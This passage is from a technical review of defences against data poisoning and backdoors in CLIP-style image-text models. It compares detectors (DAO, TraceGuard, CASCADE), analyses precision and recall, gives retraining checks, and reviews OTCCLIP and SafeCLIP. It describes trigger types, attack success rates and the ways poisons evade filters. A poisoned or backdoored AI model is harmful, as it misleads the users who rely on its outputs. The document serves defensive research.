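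### Older detectors, and what fifteen minutes buys

The comparison included three detectors designed for poisoned data and isolation forest, a general outlier detector that measures how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest. The table gives the range of AUCs over the ten attacks and the running time on CC3M with four A100 GPUs:

| Detector | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | Hours |
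|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) | 0.28–0.64 | 0.24–0.65 | 4.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.49–1.00 | 0.08–0.96 | 11.2 |
| SafeCLIP's detection step | 0.46–0.86 | 0.44–0.92 | 0.2 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94–1.00 | 0.55–0.92 | 0.3 |
| k-distance | 0.97–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 | 0.2 |
| SLOF | 0.97–1.00 | 0.71–0.99 | 0.2 |
| DAO | 0.97–1.00 | 0.71–0.98 | 0.2 |

ABL flags the examples with the lowest loss early in training, on the assumption that a model learns poisoned examples unusually fast. Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over the first ten epochs. They think ABL fails on CLIP because a pair's loss varies with the random batch it is in.

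ABL's result is also evidence on whether poisoned pairs in CLIP have unusually low losses, which the previous section left open. For the patch backdoor on ResNet-50, the AUC of 0.28 means that a random poisoned pair had a higher average loss than a random clean one 72% of the time. For the other attacks, the losses of poisoned and clean pairs were much closer. So at least in the first third of training, CLIP doesn't seem to fit these poisons faster than clean data. The losses at the end of training, which TRAK and influence functions depend on, could still be different.

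Cognitive Distillation searches each image for the smallest part that leaves the model's output unchanged. In ordinary classifiers, that part is small for poisoned images because the trigger alone determines the output. In CLIP, the researchers found that it was larger for poisoned images, so they reversed the score. The reversed score worked with ResNet-50 for every attack except the clean-label one, where the AUC was 0.49. But for the patch attack on ViT-B/16 the AUC was 0.08, which means the score should not have been reversed there.

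The detection step in SafeCLIP, a method for training CLIP on poisoned data, sorts pairs by how well the image and caption match. It does best on the patch, warping and periodic triggers and is close to chance on clean-label poisons, whose images match their captions.

Huang and colleagues say in their abstract that their detector can clean up CC3M "within 15 minutes using 4 Nvidia A100 GPUs". That one GPU-hour covers only the scoring. Training the model that supplies the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours. Someone checking whether an already trained model is poisoned can skip this training, but a developer who wants clean data before training their own model has to do it.

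### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues ranked the original CC3M images by DAO score and found two kinds of oddity at the top of the list. Some images were placeholders with the text "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the pictures they had replaced. The others were the 798 near-identical birthday cakes mentioned earlier.

The cakes stand out for the same reason poisons do. They make up about 0.03% of the data, so a batch of 2,048 contains fewer than one on average, and the model has learned to embed them apart from the other data.

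To test whether the cakes act as a backdoor, the team adapted Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a trigger by optimisation. The search adjusts a pattern and a mask until images carrying the pattern match the cake caption, with penalties that keep the mask small and both the pattern and the mask smooth. (The printed objective minimises the similarity to the caption, which must be a sign error.) It produced the trigger already described, which worked on 92% of ImageNet test images in the team's own model. The team repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model trained on Conceptual 12M and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and the recovered pattern worked on 98.9% of images.

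Almost any network will respond to a sufficiently optimised pattern, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the training data created a backdoor. As a control, the team ran the search with "a photo of great white shark" as the target and got success rates of only 45.4% and 13.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of one of the cakes, while the shark searches started from random values. Starting from a photo of a shark would have been a better control. The cake result still looks like a real association, since hundreds of copies of one caption are what an attacker would plant. But the gap between 92% and 45% may exaggerate the strength of that association.

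The case also shows how screening can lead to tracing. Once the screen has turned up a strange group and the search has recovered a trigger pattern, the investigator has a query for an attribution method. The investigator can use it to look for other pairs that contribute to the behaviour the pattern triggers, including any that the screen ranked too low to be noticed.

### Comparing captions with images before training

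A defender who doesn't want to train on suspect data can screen it with a CLIP model trained by someone else. The obvious score is CLIPScore, the similarity between the model's embeddings of an image and its caption. CLIPScore misses clean-label poisons and raises many false alarms, and Chen and colleagues show that the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap substantially.

The CASCADE detector uses the mismatch between image and caption only for an initial sort. It uses part of a captioning model to predict a caption embedding from each image, then measures how much worse the real caption fits the image than the predicted one. It sets aside the pairs with clearly small differences as clean and takes the $q$ pairs with the largest differences as a reference set of likely poisons. It then judges every remaining pair by how closely its caption resembles the captions in the reference set.

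For this last step, CASCADE gives each caption a score $\alpha$, which is 1 minus its average cosine similarity to the reference captions, and converts it into a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is the score of one reference caption measured against the others. Suppose there are 99 reference captions and a new caption resembles them less than any of them resembles the rest. Its p-value is 1/100, which is below the defender's limit of 0.05, so the defender calls the pair clean. The procedure is attractive because it is guaranteed to clear at most 5% of the poisons by mistake.

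The guarantee holds only if the reference captions and the remaining poisoned captions are interchangeable samples from one population. At the tested poisoning rate of 0.5%, the most mismatched pairs may well be mostly poisons. At 0.01%, the dataset would contain only a few hundred poisons alongside all its placeholder images from dead links, and the reference set could consist largely of mismatched pairs that aren't poisoned. The attacks in the experiments also insert a target word into stock sentences, which makes the poisoned captions unusually alike. Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the training data, so theirs would be more varied.

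### TraceGuard's argument from influence

An attacker can try to avoid whatever a detector measures, but Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a set of poisons can't hide its joint influence on the model and still work. (This is not either of the Li teams cited in earlier sections.) A few hundred poisoned pairs have to shift a model that also trains on far more clean pairs, so they have to push it in the same direction.

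Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the behaviour that the attacker wants, and suppose that the attack succeeds only if the poisons raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. Influence functions approximate the increase as a sum over the patterns $z$ that poisons share, such as a patch or a phrase:

$$\Delta J = R + r\sum_{z} I(z)$$

Here $r$ is the poisoning rate, $I(z)$ is the contribution of the poisons with pattern $z$, and $R$ is everything that the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is smaller in size than $\kappa$ and there are $n$ patterns, a successful attack needs at least one pattern with

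$$I(z)\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa-|R|}{r\,n}$$

The rarer the poisons, the larger this contribution has to be. It can be large only if many of the poisons share the pattern or if their gradients add up instead of cancelling. In any linear layer of the network, the inner product of two examples' gradients is

$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. Two examples therefore reinforce each other when the network represents them similarly and when both push its output the same way. Poisons with one target should do the second, so Li and colleagues look for signs of the first.

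The argument has the same weakness as others that sum scores. If a dataset contains far more poisons than the attack needs, $R$ includes their interaction and may not be small. The inequality also concerns the victim model's gradients, whereas the detector uses only the data and someone else's encoder. Li and colleagues accept this gap and treat the link between the two as a prediction to test.

### Six measurements on each pair

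TraceGuard embeds every image and caption with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, whose parameters stay fixed. It finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image among the images and of each caption among the captions. From these and from short phrases in the captions, it computes six features:

| Feature | What it measures | Suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | How similar the caption is to the captions of the nearest images | Low |
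| Text-to-image support | How similar the image is to the images of the nearest captions | Low |
| Support gap | How much less similar the neighbours are in the other modality | High |
| Neighbour disagreement | How far two routes through the data lead to different pairs | High |
| Phrase frequency | How common the caption's most widespread phrase is in the dataset | High |
| Erasure gain | How much image-to-text support rises after deleting one phrase | High |

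With $v_i$ for the caption embedding of pair $i$ and $N(i)$ for its ten nearest images, image-to-text support is

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_i^\top v_j$$

For example, the images nearest to the patched street scene captioned "a banana on a plate" show other streets, and their captions mention roads and shops. If these images have an average similarity of 0.8 to the street scene, but their captions have an average similarity of only 0.3 to the banana caption, then support is 0.3 and the gap is 0.5. If deleting "a banana" raises support to 0.4, the erasure gain is 0.1.

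Neighbour disagreement compares two walks that start at the same pair. One steps to a similar image and then to a similar caption, and the other takes these steps in the opposite order. For a clean pair, both walks tend to end among the same examples. From the street scene, the first walk reaches captions about streets and the second reaches pictures that look like bananas. If $P_x$ contains the probabilities of the image steps and $P_y$ those of the caption steps, the feature for pair $i$ is the length of row $i$ of $P_xP_y-P_yP_x$.

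To test the link with influence, Li and colleagues made weak, medium and strong versions of five attacks, keeping the number of poisons the same. As the attacks became more effective, the poisons moved further from the clean data on these features, while CLIPScore hardly changed. No single feature was enough. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean pairs, neighbour disagreement caught 90% of the poisons in one attack and 9% in another.

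The TraceGuard paper also compares the features directly with a gradient-based estimate of each pair's influence. For BadCLIP, an attack with an optimised visual trigger, both kinds of neighbour support had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the estimate. For Text-Guided Backdoor, which combines an ordinary trigger word with faint changes to the image, no feature had a correlation above 0.26, yet TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair. So the features can work well as a filter even when they correlate only weakly with estimated influence, and the theory explains only some of the results.

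### From six rankings to a cut-off

The six features have different scales, so TraceGuard uses ranks instead of values. It builds five rankings from them. One combines the two kinds of support, two combine erasure gain with another feature, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and one uses each pair's most suspicious rank on any feature. The agreement count $a_i$ is the number of rankings, from 0 to 5, that place pair $i$ in the top 10%. A harmless but unusual pair may come near the top of one ranking, but it should seldom do so in four or five.

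TraceGuard then picks the ranking whose top pairs have the highest agreement counts and decides how far down to cut. For the top fraction $p$ of that ranking, let $c(p)$ be the average count inside the fraction minus the average outside it. The chosen fraction has $c(p)\ge 1$ and maximises

$$p\,\big(c(p)-2\big)$$

The candidates range from 1% to 70% of the data. If $c$ is 4.0 for the top 1%, 3.5 for the top 2%, 3.0 for the top 5% and 2.2 for the top 10%, their values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.02, respectively. The method starts with the top 5% because it has the highest value.

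This first selection can be quite poor. TraceGuard therefore looks for phrases that recur in it but are uncommon in the whole dataset, and forms an alternative selection from all the pairs that contain them. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in a feature's values just below the top of its ranking and selects the pairs above it. It then removes the alternative with the greatest contrast in agreement counts, or the first selection if no alternative qualifies. Against MP-Nav, an attack on a model that generates text about images, this step raised recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean pairs removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

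Computing the features and choosing the pairs together took between half an hour and an hour on about 100,000 pairs, and over three hours on about 592,000. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of pairs, CC3M would take 16 to 20 hours, without any training.

### Nineteen attacks and four filters

Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard on 19 attack configurations. Eight target image-text training or retrieval, nine target models that generate text from images, and two come from attacks on image-only encoders. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean pairs. Of the other three filters, CLIPScore removed an average of 36.5% of the poisons, the outlier detector by Huang and colleagues removed 7.4%, and VDC, which uses a multimodal language model to check captions against images, removed 46.9%. VDC also removed 23% of the clean pairs.

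Recall on the eight image-text attacks was:

| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | Outlier detector | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 100% |
| MM-Poison | 99.7% | 99.2% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 94.9% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 99.6% |
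| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 4.0% | 100% |

CLIPScore matches or nearly matches TraceGuard on the first five, and both remove about the same share of clean pairs. TraceGuard does better on the last three and on the attacks on text-generating models, where the captions are more plausible. A defender worried only about the two attacks by Carlini and Terzis might need only the simplest filter.

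These results for the outlier detector are hard to reconcile with those its designers reported. Huang and colleagues could catch 95% of patch poisons by flagging 0.25% of the clean pairs. Here, the same detector caught 4.8% while removing 5% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance. For targeted poisoning and ToxicTextCLIP, it removed nothing. The detector gives every pair a score, so removing nothing must be due to the cut-off or a failed run and isn't evidence that the ranking was bad.

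Dataset size may also matter. Most of the CLIP tests used 100,000 pairs from CC3M, and a CLIP model trained on so little data could have poor embeddings and a weakly learned backdoor. The larger experiments by the outlier detector's designers are better evidence of how well it works, but the conflicting results suggest that it may not work without adjustment.

### Does the choice of pairs matter?

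Removing 5% of a dataset might weaken an attack whichever pairs go. To check this, Li and colleagues retrained the models after removing equally many pairs in other ways. One control removed pairs at random, and another chose them by their average rank on CLIPScore and three measures of density. A third removed exactly the poisons. The table gives the average ASR over three training runs:

| Pairs removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
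|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| By similarity and density | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| By TraceGuard | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

TraceGuard's selection works about as well as a perfect list of poisons, so the choice of pairs matters. However, the control that selects pairs by similarity and density is a weak baseline. CLIPScore alone caught 97.7% of the BadCLIP poisons in the main comparison, but the control averages it with three uninformative measures, which seems to have diluted its signal.

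The study's results for CLIPScore on BadCLIP are also inconsistent. In the experiment with weak and strong attacks, CLIPScore caught only 2% of the strong version's poisons at a threshold that flags 5% of clean pairs. The poisons in the two experiments presumably differed in how well their captions fit the images.

### False alarms and blind spots

Ideally, a screen would remove nothing from clean data. On unpoisoned examples from a single source, TraceGuard removed 5% of CC3M and between 5% and 10% of two sets from MS COCO. It removed 20% of a mixture of four sources, including 41% of the mixture's CC3M pairs. These false alarms often ranked high on several features. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43% of the pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three features.

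The amount removed therefore does not indicate whether there was an attack. For the full CC3M, 5% would be about 150,000 pairs, far too many to inspect by hand. The losses in the mixture are a particular concern for developers who pool data from many sources, since the screen could remove much of one source and almost none of another.

TraceGuard may also miss poisons when the poisoning rate is low. If it removed 5% of the pairs in each of the five attacks on CC3M, the reported figures imply poisoning rates of roughly 0.2% to 1.5%, which is 20 to 150 times the 0.01% that can be enough for a backdoor. When Li and colleagues varied the rate of BadCLIP++ on newly sampled data, TraceGuard found none of the poisons at four rates below 5%, although it removed 10% of the pairs each time. In the main test, it had found all the poisons at a rate of about 0.3%. Its success at low rates seems to depend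 a good deal on which clean pairs are in the sample.

The choice of encoder can matter just as much. With CLIP's ResNet-50, TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ poison but none from C² Attack. With ViT-B/16, it found only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poisons but nearly all of those from C² Attack. It found every patch poison with three of four substitute encoders, but only 12% with the fourth, SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which encoder to use. Screening with several encoders and removing everything that any of them flags would raise recall but also cause more false alarms.

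The tests also didn't include the clean-label patch attack that the outlier detector was worst at detecting. TraceGuard would probably detect it poorly too, because a picture of a banana captioned as a banana has ordinary neighbours in both modalities, and a small patch is unlikely to have much effect on the output of an encoder that has never learned the trigger.

An attacker who knows how TraceGuard works can sometimes hide most of the poisons from it without weakening the attack.

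Two unrelated attackers can cause a similar failure by accident, because TraceGuard removes only one group of pairs. In a dataset with equal numbers of patch and BadCLIP++ poisons, it found all of the BadCLIP++ poisons but only 4.7% of the patch poisons. When the dataset also contained BadCLIP and ToxicTextCLIP poisons, it found at least 90% of each kind except BadCLIP++, of which it found almost none. Running the screen again on the remaining data might find the group it missed, but Li and colleagues didn't test this, and each pass could discard more clean data.

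## Choosing how many pairs to remove and checking that the attack is gone

Screening produces a ranking of pairs or a list of suspect ones, and the developer must then decide how many to remove. Poisoned pairs are so rare in web data that even a very good detector flags mostly clean pairs.

### What rarity does to precision

If 300 of three million pairs are poisoned and a detector ranks all 300 in the top 1%, its precision at that cutoff is only 1%, because the top 1% contains 30,000 pairs.

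Li and colleagues report that TraceGuard flags an average of 98.4% of poisons and 5.4% of clean pairs. At those rates, it would flag 295 poisons and about 162,000 clean pairs in this dataset, or one poison in every 550 flagged pairs. The real result could well be worse, because the averages come from smaller datasets with a much larger share of poisons.

Write $\pi$ for the poisoning rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the share of clean pairs that the detector flags. Then

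$$\frac{\text{flagged poisons}}{\text{flagged clean pairs}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}$$

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the first factor, the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs, is 1/9,999. TraceGuard's average true and false positive rates raise this ratio only 18-fold among the pairs it flags. To reach a precision of 50%, a detector that catches every poisoned pair could flag no more than 0.01% of the clean pairs. TraceGuard flags 5.4% of them on average, which is 540 times that limit.

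Huang and colleagues report how many clean pairs their detectors flag when they catch 95% of the poisoned pairs. The table uses their figures for DAO with a ResNet-50 and adds the precision calculated from them. The last column assumes that the same share of clean pairs would be flagged at a poisoning rate of 0.01%.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Clean pairs flagged | Precision | Precision at 0.01% |
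|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended cartoon picture | 0.1% | 0.03% | 76% | 24% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 0.27% | 26% | 3.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 0.06% | 14% | 14% |
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.28% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 4.30% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 0.07% | 11.45% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The photo filter and the patch are about equally easy to detect, but precision differs by a factor of eight because one attack used ten times as many poisoned pairs.

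Deleting 162,000 clean pairs removes only about 5% of the collection, so such a list is still useful for purging the dataset. It can't be used to identify individual poisoned pairs, because only one in 550 pairs on it is poisoned.

### Retraining without the top 10%

Huang and colleagues tested whether such a crude cut stops an attack. They poisoned their 2.3 million CC3M pairs with one attack at a time, removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, and trained a new ResNet-50 model from scratch on the rest. They measured both the attack and clean accuracy on ImageNet:

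| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 16.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 16.7% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 16.1% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 0.5% | 16.2% | 16.7% |
| Blended cartoon picture | 75.9% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| Periodic pattern | 67.3% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% |
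| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 16.3% |

The cut removed about 230,000 pairs, of which at most 1% were poisoned, and brought the attack success rate below 1% for seven of the nine attacks. The photo-filter attack and the attack with several targets became much weaker but still sometimes worked.

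Clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point on average, and in four cases it rose. Huang and colleagues think removing the outliers does little harm because many of them are useless, such as the placeholders for missing images. That seems right for zero-shot classification. When they trained classifiers on the embeddings, the average accuracy over seven datasets usually fell by about a percentage point or less, but for three triggers with one target it fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. They report no repeat runs, so this larger drop could be due to chance.

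Smaller cuts can be enough. For the patch, removing 1% of the data, or about 23,000 pairs, stopped an attack that used 230 poisons. Huang and colleagues conclude that removing 5% is sufficient across triggers. That conclusion is generous for the photo filter, which still had an ASR of 9.6% after a 10% cut.

### Why removing most of the poisons may not help

Goel and colleagues (2024) tested partial removal on the simple BadNet attack. The attack persisted after retraining when they removed a random half of the manipulated data, but not when they removed all of it, according to the Δ-Influence paper by Li and colleagues.

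The redundancy described earlier explains why. If an attack works with $m$ poisons and the attacker has planted $N$, the search has to find more than $N-m$ of them, so its recall must exceed

$$1-\frac{m}{N}$$

If 75 poisons are enough for the attack to work, the search needs a recall above 75% when the attacker planted 300, above 95% for 1,500, and above 99% for 7,500. A filter with 98.4% recall would fail against the largest of these attacks because it would leave 120 poisons behind.

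The formula treats all poisons as equally effective, which they may not be. After TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, the attack succeeded 94.0% of the time, up from 93.1% before removal. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons that TraceGuard found and kept every clean pair, and the attack still succeeded 79.0% of the time. When they also removed the poisons that TraceGuard missed, the success rate fell to 1.6%.

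On the same attack, CLIPScore and VDC each removed about 94% of the poisons, but CLIPScore lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 46 points and VDC left it unchanged. The two filters may have left different poisons behind. VDC also removed 31% of the clean pairs, leaving fewer clean pairs to counteract the remaining poisons. The difference could also be partly due to chance, since the ASR of the model trained on unfiltered data was 93.1% in one of the team's experiments and 81.2% in another.

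The results from Huang and colleagues also show that the number of missed poisons alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives. By their detection figures, catching 95% of the clean-label poisons requires removing more than 11% of the pairs. Removing 10% must therefore have left at least 80 of the roughly 1,600 clean-label poisons, yet that backdoor disappeared. For the photo filter, removing 10% should have left at most about 115 of 2,300 poisons, but the backdoor partly survived.

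The effect of leftover poisons can also depend on how the developer trains the model. When Huang and colleagues added a second training objective, which also compares images with other images, the ASR for several targets fell from 15.0% to 0.2% on the same filtered data. A dataset that produces a safe model under one training method may therefore produce a backdoored one under another, so the developer should run the checks with the method they intend to use.

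### Checking the removal, step by step

The first step after a screen is to look for an image pattern or phrase that the top-ranked pairs share. This has to come before retraining because nobody can measure an attack success rate without knowing the trigger.

The number of pairs to inspect depends on the precision. For the patch attack, 200 pairs drawn at random from the flagged set in the table above would contain six or seven with the same checkerboard, which a person would probably notice. With one poisoned pair in 550, a random sample of 200 would contain none 70% of the time.

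In that case, counting phrases works better than looking at pictures. Suppose that 3,000 clean captions and all 300 poisoned ones mention bananas, and that TraceGuard flags clean banana pairs at its average rate. The flagged set would then contain 162 clean banana pairs and 295 poisoned ones, about 2.6 times as many banana pairs as a random selection of the same size. Poisons would make up 65% of the flagged banana pairs, compared with 0.2% of the whole flagged set. Other phrases would stand out for harmless reasons, as CC3M's birthday cakes do, so the developer still has to look at the pictures whose captions contain each phrase.

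The next step is to search the whole dataset for the pattern, including pairs that the screen ranked low. TraceGuard does this automatically for shared phrases. When tested on the Text-Guided Backdoor attack, TraceGuard's first selection contained only 25.6% of the poisons, and its final selection contained all of them. The phrase search probably found the rest, because the attack's success rate stayed at about 1% when Li and colleagues turned off TraceGuard's separate search for sharp drops in feature values.

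TraceGuard matches the exact phrases because a search by meaning would also return clean pairs about the same subject. But an attacker can vary the wording. Recall fell from 100% to 12.7% when Text-Guided Backdoor used two alternative wordings.

If the trigger is a patch, the developer could search the image files for the checkerboard, allowing for resizing and compression. A blended trigger is harder to see in any one image, but averaging a few hundred suspect images should blur their differing contents and leave the shared overlay visible. These searches don't need a model, but neither team tried them.

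After removing the expanded set, the developer retrains from scratch. One training run may not be enough to show that the attack is gone. Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor with 300 poisons worked about half the time, so a single run would have about a 50% chance of coming out clean even with every poison still in the data. Five runs would all come out clean only about 3% of the time in that case, but on CC3M they would take about 500 GPU-hours.

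The developer then measures the attack success rate on many triggered images. If an attack fails on all of $n$ independent test images, its true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence, for large $n$). This upper limit is 1% for 300 images and 31% (computed exactly) for eight.

Small test sets may have affected the TraceGuard comparison. For the patch backdoor, the reported drops in ASR for all four data filters are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests eight test images. ASR fell by 62.5 points with the outlier detector, which removed only 4.8% of the patch poisons, but by 37.5 points with TraceGuard, which removed all of them. The comparison measured each drop against a matched unfiltered model, so different starting points may also have contributed. Either way, these figures are weak evidence of which filter works better. The figure for targeted poisoning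 in the table of retraining results is also weak evidence, because Huang and colleagues chose a single image for that attack.

Overall clean accuracy would hardly show whether the model still recognises real bananas. Failing on one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the developer should test photos of the target separately.

A small fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the filter deleted too many clean pairs. For BadCLIP++, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.5% after TraceGuard's removal, but it fell further, to 94.1%, when Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned pairs.

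The last check is to remove the same number of pairs at random and train again. If that also stops the attack, then removing the flagged pairs and seeing the attack disappear is no evidence that those pairs caused it. In the random-removal control for Text-Guided Backdoor, the average ASR fell by only six points, but the standard deviation over the three runs was 22 points, so a single run could have made random removal look effective by chance. Huang and colleagues report no such control, but it would hardly change the conclusion about their patch attack, because removing 10% of the pairs at random would leave about 207 of the 230 poisoned pairs.

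All these checks can pass even if most of the removed pairs are clean. To narrow the list, the developer can put back the flagged pairs that don't share the pattern and retrain again. If the attack still fails, the developer can focus the investigation on the pairs that share the pattern. If the attack works again, some of the poisoned pairs were among those put back.

### Screening first, then attributing within the shortlist

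Attribution might also narrow the list. The developer would screen the whole dataset, then compute attribution scores only for the flagged pairs. Attribution requires a query, so the developer needs an observed failure or a trigger found by inspection. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the two Li teams tested this combination.

At TraceGuard's average rates, the shortlist would hold about 162,000 of the three million pairs, so the developer would compute and store 18 times fewer gradients. Δ-Influence scores every training example, which by the earlier estimate would take nearly a week on CC3M. Scoring only the shortlist would take about nine hours.

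Precision could improve as well. In the ECIF test with shuffled labels, attribution raised the odds that a pair was bad by a factor of about 36. If it did the same within the shortlist, the odds would rise from 1:549 to about 1:15. That calculation assumes the two methods make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because an unusual picture with a garbled caption could score high on both.

TRAK would separate poisons from clean pairs less well if its inverse matrix were computed from the shortlist alone, because the matrix gives more weight to rare gradient directions and a trigger is much less rare in the shortlist. In the earlier idealised example, the matrix gave each poison a hundred times the score of a clean pair. The shortlist would contain about 1,620 of the 30,000 clean banana pairs and 295 of the 300 poisons, so a matrix computed from it would give each poison only 5.5 times the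 score. The developer could restore the hundredfold advantage by computing the matrix from a random sample of the whole dataset, but a sample of 300,000 pairs would require 462,000 gradients in total and reduce the saving from 18-fold to about sixfold. GAS doesn't use such a matrix and would keep the full saving.

The main risk is that the shortlist omits poisons, since attribution can't recover a pair it never scores. If the screen finds 90% of the poisons and attribution finds 90% of those, together they would find 81% and miss 57 of 300 poisons. The shortlist is especially likely to omit clean-label poisons. Adding every pair whose caption mentions the target would restore most of them, and in the banana example this would add only about 3,000 pairs.

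The developer can also score a random sample of the pairs that the screen cleared. If the screen missed all 300 poisons, a sample of 100,000 pairs would contain about ten of them, and the attribution method might identify some. If the screen missed only five, the sample would probably contain none, even though three poisoned pairs can be enough for a targeted attack.

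## Cleaning or hardening the model without naming the pairs

Someone who downloads a trained CLIP model usually doesn't get the training data, so they have no pairs to screen or score. A developer who has the data may still doubt that the search found every poisoned pair. Both can use defences that act on the model instead. Some change how CLIP trains so it learns less from false captions. Others repair a model that already has a backdoor, usually by training it further on a small clean dataset.

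### Swapping captions during training

A false caption can only mislead CLIP if the model trains on it together with the attacker's image. RoCLIP (Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) therefore swaps captions during training. According to *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions from the training data and, at regular intervals, pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of the image's own. It would then pair the patched street scene with a caption about a street.

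This works only while the model still matches the picture to captions about streets. Once it has learned to associate the patch with bananas, the most similar caption in the pool may be about bananas too. Between swaps, the model trains on the original pairs, including the poisoned ones.

SafeCLIP, the method from *Better Safe than Sorry*, sorts the pairs into a safe set and a risky set. It matches images with captions only in the safe set. In the risky set, it trains the model to match each image with an altered copy of that image, and each caption with an altered copy of that caption, so a false caption there can't affect what the model learns about its image. However, Zhang and colleagues report that with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, SafeCLIP put more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky set. Even if that set contained every poisoned pair, they would make up less than 1% of it, so it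 couldn't serve as a list of suspected pairs.

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare one embedding of the whole image with one embedding of the whole caption, and a small inconsistency can get lost in such a summary. Zhang and colleagues propose OTCCLIP, which compares regions of the image with words of the caption. It uses optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest plan for moving one set of quantities onto another. If $S_{uv}$ is the similarity of region $u$ and word $v$, the distance between image and caption is

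$$d=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

where $T_{uv}$ is the share that the plan assigns to that region and word. The shares add up to 1, and each region and each word has a fixed total. (The full formula has another term that makes the plan faster to compute.)

Suppose the street scene has two regions, a road and a shopfront, and a caption has the words "road" and "shops". If the matching similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the other two are 0.2, the best plan puts half of the total weight on each match, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. If every region has a similarity of 0.1 with every word of the banana caption, the distance to that caption is 0.9. OTCCLIP picks the closest caption from a pool of 10,000. It also adds terms to the loss that align regions with words and preserve the relations within each image and each caption.

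Zhang and colleagues trained models with a ResNet-50 from scratch on one million pairs from CC3M. The table gives attack success rates, followed by accuracy and training time:

| | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Patch (BadNet) | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean-label | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
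| Warping (WaNet) | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.9% | 10.5% |
| Time per epoch | not given | 1 h 23 min | 4 h 11 min | 2 h 7 min |

OTCCLIP has the best results, but its lead over SafeCLIP is small here. The lead is larger on MS COCO, where the blended attack succeeded 36.7% of the time against SafeCLIP and 0% against OTCCLIP. The results for targeted poisoning are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 target images. An attack that failed on all 16 could still have a true success rate as high as 17%.

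The comparison with RoCLIP may be unfair. The backdoor attacks poisoned 0.5% of the pairs, 50 times the rate that can be enough to backdoor CLIP. Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, cite a result from RoCLIP's own paper in which RoCLIP lowered the success rate from 78% to zero, with only 150 poisons in a million pairs. They also credit that paper with the same accuracy figures, 9.6% and 6.63%, that appear in the OTCCLIP comparison, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have copied these figures instead of measuring them again.

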